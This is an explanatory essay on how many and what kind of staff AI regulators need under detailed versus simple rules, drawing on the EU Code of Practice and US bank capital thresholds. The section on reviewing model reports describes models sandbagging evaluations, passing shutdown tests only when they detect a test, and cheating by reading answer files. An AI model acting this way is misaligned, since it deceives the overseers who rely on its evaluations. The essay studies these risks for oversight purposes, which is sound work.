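# Regulator staffing and the choice between detailed and simple AI rules

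## What a regulator has to do under detailed rules and under simple ones

Governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI systems. How many officials they need to enforce the rules, and what training those officials need, depends a good deal on how legislators word them. For example, a developer might send its regulator a model report, a long document that describes an AI model, the tests the developer ran for dangerous abilities and the safeguards it added. If the law requires adequate safeguards, an official has to decide whether the tests were thorough enough, whether the safeguards would hold against someone trying to get round them, and how much remaining risk is too much. These judgments require an understanding of machine-learning experiments. If the law requires only that the developer publish the report, the official just has to check that it is on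 the company's website, which requires no knowledge of machine learning.

The first official works under prescriptive regulation, meaning detailed rules on what a firm must do, document and submit, all of which the regulator must then check. "Adequate" is an example of what lawyers call a standard, a general requirement whose meaning officials and courts settle when they apply it. (Writers on AI policy often use "principle" for much the same thing.) The second official enforces a blunt rule, a simple limit or duty whose breach can be established from one or a few facts with little judgement. Under either design, what a regulator can do depends on its supervisory capacity, meaning the skilled staff hours, model access, equipment and legal powers it has for checking firms. Governments have found it especially hard to hire technical staff, meaning people who can judge AI evaluations, training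 methods or security, as distinct from lawyers, policy officers and administrators.

### Length and judgement

The number of items in a rule and the amount of judgement each item takes are separate properties. People often conflate them when they describe detailed rules as hard to enforce and short ones as easy.

In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, a 1983 law article, Diver distinguished a rule's length from the difficulty of applying it, using an example from American aviation, where the regulator grounded commercial pilots at sixty. He compared three versions of such a rule. The first bars anyone from piloting a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday. The second bars anyone who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". The third consists of tables that combine age, experience, hours flown, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and it bars any pilot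 who falls into a listed combination. The tables are by far the longest version, yet two clerks with the pilot's medical file could work through them and would get the same answer. Two doctors could easily disagree about whether a pilot poses an "unreasonable risk", even though that version fits on one line. Diver adds that this one judgement may rest on as many subsidiary questions, and as complex ones, as the tables contain, all of which the short wording leaves the official to identify and answer.

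Diver also sketched an experiment to measure the difference. Researchers would ask a sample of people to apply the rule to hypothetical cases, then record how often they agreed with one another and how long they took. Researchers could also record how often the answers matched what the rule's author wanted, but that measures whether the rule is a good one. Diver thought such measurements expensive and only a rough proxy, but agreement and speed are useful for thinking about what staff a regulator needs. If a rule is only slow to apply, the regulator can hire more people with ordinary training. If competent people disagree about how it applies, hiring more of them will not help much, and the regulator needs specialists whose judgement it is prepared to defend.

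Here are four requirements that a government might place on AI developers, sorted by the two properties. The safety framework in the last row is a developer's written account of how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models.

| Requirement | Number of items | Judgement per item |
|---|---|---|
| Long checklist (keep this log, name a security officer, run this test before release) | Many | Little |
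| Duty to have "adequate mitigation" | One | A great deal |
| Numerical cap on the computing power used to train a model | One | Little, once the figure is known |
| Duty to publish a safety framework | One | Little |

Long checklists of this kind work in other fields. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give the example of American biosafety guidance, which even specifies where a laboratory should put its handwashing sinks. An inspector needs time to get through such a list but does not need to be a virologist. A model report that officials must judge for adequacy has many items and requires a lot of judgement on each, a combination missing from the table. Prescriptive AI regulation demands so much of experts because of this combination, not because of detail alone.

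Checking a developer's training compute against a cap takes almost no judgement, but somebody has to obtain the compute figure first. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, an encyclopedia entry on the economics of law, considers cases in which firms know the details of their own conduct but the state can learn them only with great difficulty. A cap on training compute may be such a case. The problem hardly arises with a publication duty, since the evidence is public by definition.

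Real statutes mix these types, sometimes within a sentence. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved in September 2025, requires large developers to have a safety framework. According to the Legislature's digest of the bill, a developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" it. Anyone can check publication in minutes, apart from an occasional dispute over what counts as conspicuous. To check whether a company follows its framework, an official has to see inside the company and understand what it is doing. The act backs its duties with civil penalties, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. An agency short of technical staff would probably enforce the publication requirement but take implementation largely on trust.

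A rule that looks entirely specific can also be enforced in more than one way. Schuett and colleagues offer as a possible rule that a developer must evaluate a frontier system for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. An official can quickly check that an evaluation took place, but it takes longer to check that the evaluation could have detected dangerous capabilities. The number of experts available may determine which check the regulator adopts. The quicker check invites what Schuett and colleagues call a box-ticking attitude, or even attempts to game the rule. They cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as a stark case of such gaming.

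A vague standard can also become more like a rule. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content. In his terms, a rule has its content before anyone acts, and a standard gets it afterwards, when someone judges the act. Either can be crude or detailed. Tax codes, for example, are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if a court simply asked it what a person ought to pay. He also points out that a vague ban on releasing hazardous substances works almost like a rule if everyone knows that the court will rely on a particular government study of which substances are dangerous. By the same reasoning, a duty of "adequate mitigation" takes much less work to administer once the regulator has issued guidance that everybody accepts as the meaning of "adequate", though the regulator still needs experts to write that guidance.

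### Thresholds that trigger and thresholds that limit

A law with a number in it can be less blunt than it looks, because the number may only determine which firms or models the law covers. Such a number is a trigger threshold, and it doesn't forbid anything itself. A limit threshold is a number that nobody may cross, or that brings a fixed consequence when somebody does. A motorway speed limit is a limit threshold. If a camera records a car at 85 miles per hour where the limit is 70, there is little left to discuss.

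The thresholds in current AI law mostly trigger extra duties for developers. The EU AI Act, as Schuett and colleagues describe it, uses a threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, added up over the whole of training) to identify general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. These are the most capable of the models that can do many kinds of task. President Biden's executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers had to report to the government. Neither figure prohibits a larger model. Schuett and colleagues call such thresholds an "initial filter" because computing power is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. A European developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the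 AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these duties.

A numerical trigger saves officials some work because they do not have to argue about which developers the law covers. But every developer it covers must submit filings, meaning any documents a developer must give its regulator, and someone has to read them. Lowering the trigger therefore brings in more filings and requires more reviewers. By contrast, lowering a limit makes more conduct unlawful and may well cause more disputes, but it does not by itself give officials more safety arguments to assess.

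A law's wording can obscure whether its threshold is a prohibition or a trigger for supervision. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, proposes that a statute forbid developers to train a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. This threshold is worded as a prohibition but works as a trigger, because a developer that submits can train the model and then comes under continuing supervision by officials who read its internal documents, interview its staff and can delay a release. This regime needs more expert staff than any other mentioned so far. Wills accepts that the supervisors need enough technical expertise to engage with developers and that the agency has to compete with industry to hire them.

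A limit threshold can also be hard to check if the quantity it limits is hard to measure. One requirement that Schuett and colleagues collect from the literature is a duty to keep the level of risk below a set threshold. If the law capped the estimated yearly probability of a catastrophe, the cap would be a true limit, but all the difficulty would lie in checking the estimate.

### The jobs that every regime has to staff

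Whether rules are detailed or simple, someone has to write them, find out which firms they cover, check what those firms do, decide whether the firms have broken the rules, and defend that decision in court. Detailed and simple rules require technical staff at different points in this process.

| Job | Filings judged against a standard | Blunt rule |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rule | Few experts for the text, more for any guidance | Experts to choose the limit or duty, and to revise it |
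| Finding who is covered | Few, if the law has a clear trigger | Few, if the relevant fact is visible |
| Checking | Experts for every filing | Administrators, plus measurement specialists where firms can hide the fact |
| Deciding | Experts alongside lawyers | Mostly lawyers and administrators |
| Defending the decision | Experts in each contested case | Experts mainly to justify the choice of rule |

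*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992), a paper in the economics of law, argued that rules typically take more work than standards to create but less to interpret and apply. So writing a precise rule is most worthwhile when officials will use it many times. Diver found that agencies behaved roughly this way. Of four agencies whose penalty systems he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had the largest caseload and also the most transparent standard for setting penalties.

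The usual argument for bright lines, that they help an agency get through many small cases, has little force for frontier AI, because few companies build such models and each one raises large questions. Licensing is similar. Diver observed that policymakers tend to write looser criteria for it because the decisions are complicated and, in many fields, infrequent. The argument from staffing therefore has to be that a regulator may lack the people to judge even a handful of filings properly.

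Schuett and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same shortage. They assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules. Drafting a good rule requires knowing what good behaviour looks like, and nobody knows this very well yet for frontier AI. They therefore recommend starting mostly with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently building regulatory capacity. They add that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions are wrong.

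Schuett and colleagues assume that assessing a company's practices is easier than drafting a detailed rule. That is plausible for any single occasion, because a reviewer can compare companies and make each justify itself, without having to invent the right practice. But assessment has to be repeated for every new model, while a rule needs work only when it has to be revised, though that is often in a field that changes this fast. A government that could borrow good experts for six months but not keep them might do better to have them write a rule, even if Schuett and colleagues are right that drafting is harder. Their recommendation also depends on the close oversight and new capacity actually being put in place.

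Legislatures can also be expected to choose the design that needs more staff, whether or not the agency has them. Diver notes that agreement becomes harder to reach as more people must agree and as their values diverge, so collective bodies tend to favour open-ended formulas. Members who could never agree on a number can all vote for "adequate". The agency must then resolve their disagreement case by case.

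Courts can intervene against both vague standards and rigid rules. Diver opens his article with an American judge who stopped a state liquor board from refusing further licences until it wrote down what its "public interest" standard meant, and with a federal court that ordered the Federal Communications Commission to consider requests for waivers from a rigid rule about radio channels. Waivers can greatly increase the staff a blunt rule needs. An age limit of sixty takes few staff to apply until fit sixty-year-olds may ask for exemptions, and Diver warns that handling their petitions can consume many of the same resources as a vaguer standard. An agency can sometimes refuse exemptions, since the Supreme Court has declined to make waivers a universal requirement and a federal appeals court upheld the age-60 rule in 1960. Still, any estimate of the staff needed for a blunt rule should include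 an assumption about exemptions.

### Why banking is the usual comparison

Bank regulation comes up often in discussions of AI regulation, for two reasons. Supervision in Wills's sense, which combines broad powers to gather information with discretion to act on it, developed in bank oversight. International bank rules have also moved from one design to the other within living memory.

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials who favoured simpler rules, describes how international bank capital rules became longer and more complex. The first Basel Accord, agreed in 1988, set the minimum capital, or own funds, that internationally active banks must hold against possible losses. It ran to 30 pages and sorted assets into five risk weights from zero to 100 per cent. A person could work out the required ratio with "pad and pen". Critics complained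 that such coarse categories ignored real differences in risk, and banks learned to exploit them. In 1996 an amendment let banks use their own internal models to calculate capital against market risk. Basel II, agreed in 2004, ran to 347 pages. It extended internal models to credit risk and encouraged banks to adopt them, since the models were designed to give lower capital charges.

Supervisors had to do a different kind of work, which was a bigger change than the extra pages. A bank that wanted to use its own model needed its supervisor's approval, so officials who had once checked a calculation now had to judge whether a bank's statistical model of its own risks was sound. An AI regulator reviewing a developer's model report is in much the same position. The developer has designed the tests, run them and written up the results, and the official has to judge whether the tests were good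 enough to rely on.

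## How a detailed AI safety filing is reviewed

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a demanding safety filing in enough detail to trace how an official would review one. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models that pose systemic risk under the AI Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they meet the Act's duties, although following it is not conclusive proof. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent developer to stay out. Developers that stay out must still meet the Act's duties, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information. The regulator probably spends more time on each of their models, since their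 documents need not follow the Code's format.

### What a developer files and when

The safety framework covers the whole company. The developer states in it when during development it will run quick extra tests and who is responsible for what. The developer also defines risk tiers, which are levels of risk set mainly by what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. The tiers must be measurable, and for each risk at least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached. The developer also states which safeguards each tier would need and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

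The model report covers a single model. The developer describes the model, its training and its expected uses, and supplies the instructions the model is meant to follow. In the core of the report, the developer explains in detail why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would fail. The developer must support this with the results of every relevant evaluation, an account of how it ran and scored each one, and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs. The report also covers safeguards and their limitations, security against theft, any reports by outside evaluators, and plans for developing the model over the next six months.

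| Filing | When the AI Office receives it | When the developer updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the developer's final internal approval, which must come at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | As needed, with a reassessment at least every 12 months |
| Model report | By the time the model goes on the market | When something materially undermines the justification, and at least every six months for the developer's most capable models, with some exceptions |
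| Serious incident report | Two to 15 days after the developer learns that its model was involved, depending on the harm | At least every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, then a final report within 60 days |
| Supporting documentation on architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request | Continuously |

A developer can send the model report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must send an interim version straight away, with its reasons for going ahead and any developments that change the wider risk picture.

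The developer doesn't have to wait for an official's approval under any of these deadlines. The model report can arrive on the day of release, so customers are already using the model when the official starts reading. If the review takes longer than six months, the next version of the report may arrive before the official finishes.

The Code allows a lighter filing for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, which is one that has already been through the full process or was on the market before the Code came out. The developer can then skip outside evaluation and the six-monthly updates. To qualify, the new model must not raise any materially different risk scenario, score more than negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, or have any known difference that could be expected to raise the risk materially. This can save everyone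 a lot of work, but an official has to decide whether the claim of similarity is true, which takes much the same expertise as a full review.

### Completeness

Suppose a developer starts selling access to a model that is good at writing software. The developer's safety framework has a tier for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, and a model enters the tier if it solves half of 40 simulated break-ins. The new model solved 12, so the developer concludes that it is below the tier and that its ordinary safeguards, mainly a filter that blocks harmful requests, are enough.

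An administrator can check most of the report for completeness. This means confirming that it includes the five samples per evaluation, the instructions given to the model, and the outside evaluators' reports, or an explanation if the developer used no outside evaluator. Templates such as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) help with this. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models, and its example is written as if by a hypothetical developer. It follows the Code's structure closely, with some material from California's SB 53. If developers adopt a common layout, officials will find gaps faster, though a developer can also fill in a template without much thought.

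Some gaps are visible only to a specialist. The Code requires the report to include all results relevant to understanding the risks. If the developer ran a second set of cyber tests, got a worse result and left it out, the report would look complete to anyone who did not know that developers normally run such tests.

Even the sections on company organisation take some interpretation. The Code requires developers to allocate responsibility for systemic risk, and it gives them a safe harbour, a set of arrangements that counts as meeting the duty. For example, the executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, which an official can check against an organisation chart. But the arrangements need only be "appropriate" to the risk, and the same commitment requires developers to promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation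 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this one commitment out of ten. It analyses the wording, the surrounding law and the purpose of the text, and compares the duties with practice in other safety-critical industries. Its recommendations include a detailed checklist. As described earlier, once experts have written guidance like this, a vague duty becomes easier to check. The commitments on evaluating models would be much harder to reduce to a checklist, because the methods keep changing.

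### Do the risk scenarios fit the model?

Before testing a model, a developer must identify what could go wrong. The Code names four risks every developer must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large numbers of people or of important decision-makers. The developer must also look for other systemic risks. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

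The official has to check these scenarios against the model and the way the developer sells it. In the invented example, the developer might have imagined a criminal who types questions into a chat window. If customers can also connect the model to other software and let it work unattended for hours, a criminal could tell it to search thousands of company networks for weaknesses, which is more worrying. Tests designed for the chat window would reveal little about that risk. The Code requires developers to test a model with the tools and surrounding software they expect it to have in use.

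To notice the missing scenario, the official needs to know how attackers work. That knowledge will probably be of little help with the biological scenarios, which require an understanding of how difficult each step of making a weapon is. The European Commission has recruited a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to support the AI Office. One reviewer is unlikely to cover all of their fields, which include capability evaluation, risk assessment methods, technical safeguards, cyber offence and developers' own security.

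### Did the tests bring out the model's full ability?

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the testers worked at "elicitation," which means getting the model to do as well as it can. They might improve its instructions, give it tools, allow it more computing time per task, or train it further on similar tasks. A poor score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the testers did not bring it out.

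The Code requires testers to use methods that are at least state of the art and to match or exceed the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario. Its glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond accepted best practice. So an official who reads that the model had a command line and ten attempts at each task has to know whether good testers would have given it more that month. People who run evaluations can usually tell, but an official who only reads about them would find it difficult.

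Faults in the test can also lower a score. The Code mentions two, software bugs and refusals, where the model declines a task it could have done. Suppose eight of the invented model's 28 failed break-ins were due to test software crashes or refusals. If the model could have solved all eight, its true score would be 20 out of 40, which is the threshold for the dangerous tier, so the developer's conclusion would depend on those eight faulty runs.

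If the developer picks the five samples at random from the 40 runs, there is about a 31 per cent chance that they include none of the eight faulty ones. The Code lets the AI Office ask for more samples, and with 20 the chance of missing all eight falls to about one in 600. But each sample may record a long series of actions by the model, and someone with the right training has to read it closely enough to tell a crash or a refusal from a genuine attempt that failed.

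More samples help less if the model fails on purpose. The Code counts it as deception when a model detects that it is being evaluated and underperforms. Evaluators call this "sandbagging", and the Code requires developers to use methods that minimise the risk of it. A deliberate failure may look the same as a genuine one in the record. Reviewers can look for clues in the model's chain of thought, the working that many models write out before they answer. But a chain of thought can become harder for humans to read, and Samwald and colleagues ask developers to disclose if this has happened. They also note that training a model on examples of bad behaviour can make later bad behaviour harder to identify.

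A model that recognises a test can also distort evaluations of how it tends to behave, such as whether it obeys an instruction to shut down. If it behaved well only when it detected a test, it would get an excellent result, and the write-up would give the official no reason to doubt that result.

Models can also cheat on tests. In a simulated break-in, the test designers might leave the answer in a file that the model can open. A model that reads the file scores a point without breaking into anything, so the test overstates its hacking ability and would make the developer more cautious than necessary. The same shortcut in a test of whether the model can build safe software would make the model look safer than it is. The score is the same whether or not the model cheated, so the official has to examine the test environment and the record of what the model did.

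Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says that models have become so advanced that evaluating them is increasingly difficult and takes a high level of expertise and enough time (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*). She has also said that developers do not seem to devote enough time and resources to testing (newmoney, *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*). If she is right, officials can't assume that a long report reflects careful work, and will themselves have to examine more of the tests.

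### Do the results support the claimed risk level?

Even if the eight runs turn out to be fine and 12 out of 40 is a valid score, the official still has to decide what it shows. If the 40 break-ins are a random sample of all similar ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the model's true success rate is about 18 to 45 per cent. The whole range is below half, which supports the developer, though the upper end is close to half.

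But the 40 break-ins are probably not a random sample. The developer chose or built them, and real company networks differ from simulated ones in ways that could make an attack easier or harder. The Code requires developers to show that their results are a fair guide to how the model would behave outside the test, which it calls external validity. The official also has to ask why the tier starts at half the tasks, since completing one very hard break-in may matter more than completing 20 easy ones. Comparisons with human experts can help, and the Code requires them where they apply, but somebody has to judge whether the humans were skilled enough and had enough time.

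The developer must also leave a safety margin to allow for tests that understate the model's ability, improvements after the test and safeguards that fail. The Code requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk. One developer might treat a score of 12 against a threshold of 20 as comfortable, while another might expect the next round of training to close the gap within months. An official who has read reports from several developers can better judge between these two views than someone who has read only one developer's report. Statistical training is essential at this step, but it is not enough to determine how large the margin should be.

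A developer may state its estimate of a risk as a single word such as "moderate", a score, a grid of likelihood and severity, or a probability distribution. Officials therefore can't directly compare estimates from different developers.

### Would the safeguards and the security hold?

If the developer relies on safeguards to make a risk acceptable, it has to test them against people trying to get round them. In the invented example, the developer asks skilled testers to trick the filter into letting harmful requests through. The official will want to know who the testers were, how long they had, and whether they could use the tricks that attackers already share. A report that testers found no way past the filter is much stronger evidence if ten specialists tried for a month than if two employees tried for an afternoon.

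The security measures are meant to prevent theft of the model. A thief who copies the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces) can run it without the developer's filter. The Code lists protections that an official can mostly verify with a checklist, such as multi-factor authentication, strong encryption, a register of every device that holds a copy, and a check at least every six months on who has access. A developer may replace listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, and a security specialist then has to judge whether they do.

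The official must also judge whether the protections are sufficient. The developer sets a goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. Under the Code, these should include disloyal employees and non-state groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. The best evidence would come from testers who had tried to break in. The developer must run such tests as often as the risk warrants, and the official must decide whether they were realistic.

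### What to ask next and when to rerun a test

After this reading, the official will usually have more questions than findings. Christoph describes the legal powers the AI Office has had since August 2026 to pursue those questions. It can demand documents and information from a developer and fine one that gives incomplete or misleading answers. If the information is insufficient, or if the scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model, including its source code.

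A good question takes the regulator little effort to ask and is hard to answer with general reassurance. In the invented example, the official could ask for all 40 records and for the score excluding crashes and refusals. The official could also ask the developer to repeat the failed break-ins with the bugs fixed, the refusals trained out and more time for each task. The developer already has the test set up, so it can do this far faster than anyone else. If the new score is 13, that would largely settle the matter.

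It makes sense for the regulator to rerun a developer's test when the answer would change the outcome and the official has reason to doubt the developer's result. For instance, a score might be close to a tier boundary, an outside evaluator might have reached a different result, or the model might have shown signs of recognising the test. A rerun also makes sense when the model has changed since the developer tested it, because the earlier result may no longer hold. The regulator then needs the test environment, enough computing power, a version of the model with few or no safeguards, and staff who can get the test running. The Code encourages developers to make their tests reproducible by securely releasing data, code and documentation to the AI Office. If a developer has not done so, the regulator's engineers have to rebuild the test before they can run it.

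The Code gives 20 business days as an example of the minimum time appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks with most methods, and this is its only figure for how long an evaluation takes. The 20 days cover designing or adapting a test, fixing it, running it and analysing the results, and the same standard applies to a developer's own team and to outside evaluators. The Code's example of a reasonable search for outside evaluators is a public call that stays open for 20 business days, so a developer that has not yet found any needs at least eight weeks for the call and one evaluation. The Code requires adequate staffing but does not specify how many people a test takes.

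The Code suggests that a member of an evaluation team should have a doctorate or equivalent experience relevant to the risk, have designed an evaluation method that is widely used or peer-reviewed, or have worked for three years in a directly relevant field. It has no such guidelines for officials, but an official with much weaker qualifications would find it hard to challenge what the evaluators write.

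### How many reviewers this takes

A simple formula gives a first estimate of the staff a regulator needs:

Staff = filings per year × hours per filing ÷ reviewing hours per person per year

Every input below is an assumption. Suppose twelve developers each submit five substantial filings a year, perhaps an updated framework, two model reports and two updates to those reports, for a total of 60 filings. Each reviewer has 1,200 hours a year for reviewing, after holidays, training, meetings and other duties.

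The figure of twelve developers is the easiest of these to check, and it is plausible. The Code's chairs said they had assumed that about 5 to 15 developers would have systemic-risk duties, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. TVN24 reports that the Commission sent its first questions about safety to about ten developers.

The hours per filing are much less certain. The 600-hour breakdown below is invented to illustrate how the work might be divided among kinds of expertise.

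| Step | Expertise | Assumed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness and company responsibilities | Administrators and lawyers | 20 |
| Risk scenarios | Specialists in each risk, such as biosecurity or cyberattacks | 80 |
| Test methods and elicitation | Machine-learning engineers who have run evaluations | 180 |
| Results and claimed risk level | Statisticians and risk specialists | 120 |
| Safeguards | People experienced in getting round them | 70 |
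| Security | Information-security specialists | 70 |
| Follow-up questions and written findings | All of the above | 60 |

At 600 hours each, 60 filings take 36,000 hours, or 30 reviewers. Suppose officials also rerun one test for each of the four risks the Code names, with two people working on each test for the Code's 20 business days. At seven and a half hours a day, that adds 1,200 hours per filing. Another 200 hours for arranging access, setting up the tests and writing up the results would bring the total, including the original 600, to 2,000 hours per filing, and the regulator would need 100 reviewers.

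In practice a regulator would rerun tests for only some filings. If it reran them for one in five, it would need 44 reviewers. The number of developers matters just as much. With five developers instead of twelve, the regulator would need about 13 reviewers if it reran no tests and 42 if it reran tests for every filing. With fifteen developers, those figures rise to about 38 and 125. The chairs also warned that the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon cover hundreds of models. Reviewing two hundred model reports a year, at 600 hours each, would take 100 reviewers without any reruns.

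The chairs recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. This matches the estimate that includes reruns but doesn't confirm it, because the unit has other work and the estimate's inputs are guesses.

The formula treats reviewers as interchangeable, but only engineers who have run evaluations can examine the test methods. Based on the hours in the table, 60 filings need nine of these engineers. An office with 30 reviewers but only three such engineers could examine the test methods in 20 of the 60 filings. The formula also leaves out experience and turnover. A team will probably review a developer's second report faster because it already knows the company and its methods, while a team that keeps losing people will be slower.

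### Why a busy office is a slow one

The estimate of 30 reviewers also leaves no spare time, since it gives the office exactly as many hours as the filings need on average. Filings don't arrive evenly, however. Hours that go unused in a quiet month are lost, so the office never catches up after a busy one and the backlog grows without limit.

Queueing theory, the branch of mathematics that studies waiting lines, has a standard result for the simplest case. One team reviews filings in the order they arrive. They arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around an average, which is the working time. Utilisation is the share of the team's available time that the incoming work takes up. The result is:

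Average time in the system = working time ÷ (1 − utilisation)

A filing's time in the system runs from its arrival to the end of its review. The example of a team at 80 per cent utilisation shows where the formula comes from. In this model, a new filing has on average 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 4 filings ahead of it, including the one under review. It therefore waits an average of four working times, and its own review takes one more, for a total of five.

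Suppose the 30 reviewers form six teams of five, and each team handles two developers. A team has 6,000 reviewing hours a year, enough for ten 600-hour filings, so each filing takes about five weeks.

| Utilisation | Filings per team per year | Average time in the system, in working times | Average time in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 2 | About 10 weeks |
| 80% | 8 | 5 | About 6 months |
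| 95% | 9.5 | 20 | About 2 years |

If reviewers are busy 80 per cent of the time, the average review ends just as the developer's next six-monthly update is due. If they are busy 95 per cent of the time, it would end about two years after the model went on sale. With 60 filings a year, keeping utilisation down to 80 per cent would take about 38 reviewers instead of 30, or 125 instead of 100 if they rerun tests for every filing.

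The real delays could be shorter than this. Six-monthly updates arrive on a known schedule, and teams that are free can help those that are busy. Review times may also vary less than the formula assumes. If every review took the same time, the average delay at 80 per cent utilisation would be three working times instead of five. Officials can also review the riskiest models first or read some reports less closely, though reading less closely means giving up part of the review.

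A serious incident can lengthen delays further by pulling a whole team away from its filings for weeks. Developers may well also release models close together, since they compete and tend to respond to one another's launches. If four model reports reached one team in the same week, the team would not open the last one for almost four months, even if it had no other work and received no other filings all year. The model described in that report could be on sale throughout.

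## How a simple threshold is enforced

A simple threshold should need very few staff to enforce, since an official only has to compare a firm's figure with the number in the law. American bank supervisors have applied limits of this kind since the early 1990s, and government auditors studied how they worked after 2007, when hundreds of banks failed. The fixed numbers saved supervisors a lot of argument about when to close a bank, but supervisors still had to find out whether the banks' figures were right.

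### The leverage ratio

The simplest of these limits is on the leverage ratio, which is a bank's capital (its assets minus its debts) divided by its total assets, with no adjustment for how risky the assets are. A bank with $100 billion of assets and $96 billion of debts has $4 billion of capital, so its leverage ratio is 4 per cent. If $1 billion of its loans turn out to be worthless, its capital falls to $3 billion and its assets to $99 billion, and the ratio drops to about 3 per cent.

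The international minimum leverage ratio is 3 per cent. Most big banks stay well above it. Large international banks averaged 6.2 per cent at the end of 2024, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Highlights of the Basel III monitoring exercise as of 31 December 2024*.

Unlike a risk-weighted ratio, a leverage ratio treats a government bond and a speculative property loan alike. Haldane and Madouros found that, among about 100 large banks, those that failed or needed rescuing in the crisis had started with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than the survivors, while their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, however, only the risk-weighted ratio was a statistically significant predictor of failure. One explanation they offer is that American banks already faced a leverage limit, which may have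 pushed them towards riskier assets.

### Fixed consequences for falling capital

In the 1980s American supervisors often gave troubled banks years to recover. *Prompt and Forceful Regulatory Actions Needed*, 1991 testimony by Congress's audit agency, GAO, covers 72 cases. GAO thought supervisors could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of them. It proposed a "tripwire" system that would require supervisors to act when a bank engaged in specific unsafe practices.

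Congress passed a version of this the same year. Its main part, prompt corrective action, sorts banks into five categories by their capital. The table shows the figures in force during the crisis, from GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011). Regulators have since raised some of them. Tier 1 capital is mainly shareholders' money, and total capital adds items such as some long-term debt.

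| Category | Total capital, risk-weighted | Tier 1 capital, risk-weighted | Leverage ratio | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | None |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | No deposits bought through brokers without a waiver |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 4% | Below 4% | No dividends, limits on growth, a plan to restore capital |
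| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 3% | Below 3% | Also limits on executives' pay and, in most cases, an order to raise capital |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% of assets or less | Closure within 90 days, in most cases |

A bank is put in a lower category if it misses the threshold for any one of the three ratios. GAO gives the example of a fast-growing bank with 9 per cent total capital, 6 per cent Tier 1 capital and a leverage ratio of 3.5 per cent. The bank passes the first two tests but is undercapitalised because its leverage ratio is too low.

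The basic restrictions apply automatically. A bank may not pay dividends once it becomes undercapitalised, even if no official has notified it. Supervisors can order further measures, but they have to make that decision and defend it.

### What happened after 2007

Officials applied the rule as Congress had written it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), the Offices of Inspector General of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, counted 117 banks that became critically undercapitalised between January 2006 and March 2010. Supervisors closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. They told the inspectors general that it helped to have a "bright line" that state regulators and bankers easily understood. Supervisors told GAO that the rule also strengthened state officials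 under heavy pressure to give a bank more time.

Closing banks on schedule does not seem to have saved the insurance fund much money. GAO counted 569 banks that became undercapitalised or worse between the start of 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed in that period, and every failure cost the fund money. The median loss was 27.7 per cent of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1 per cent for the 25 banks that failed without first becoming undercapitalised or worse. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated the saving at one to three percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

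With only 25 banks in the comparison group, GAO could easily have missed a modest benefit. The comparison also leaves out banks that held extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds and so never failed. FDIC officials said banks often held extra capital for this reason.

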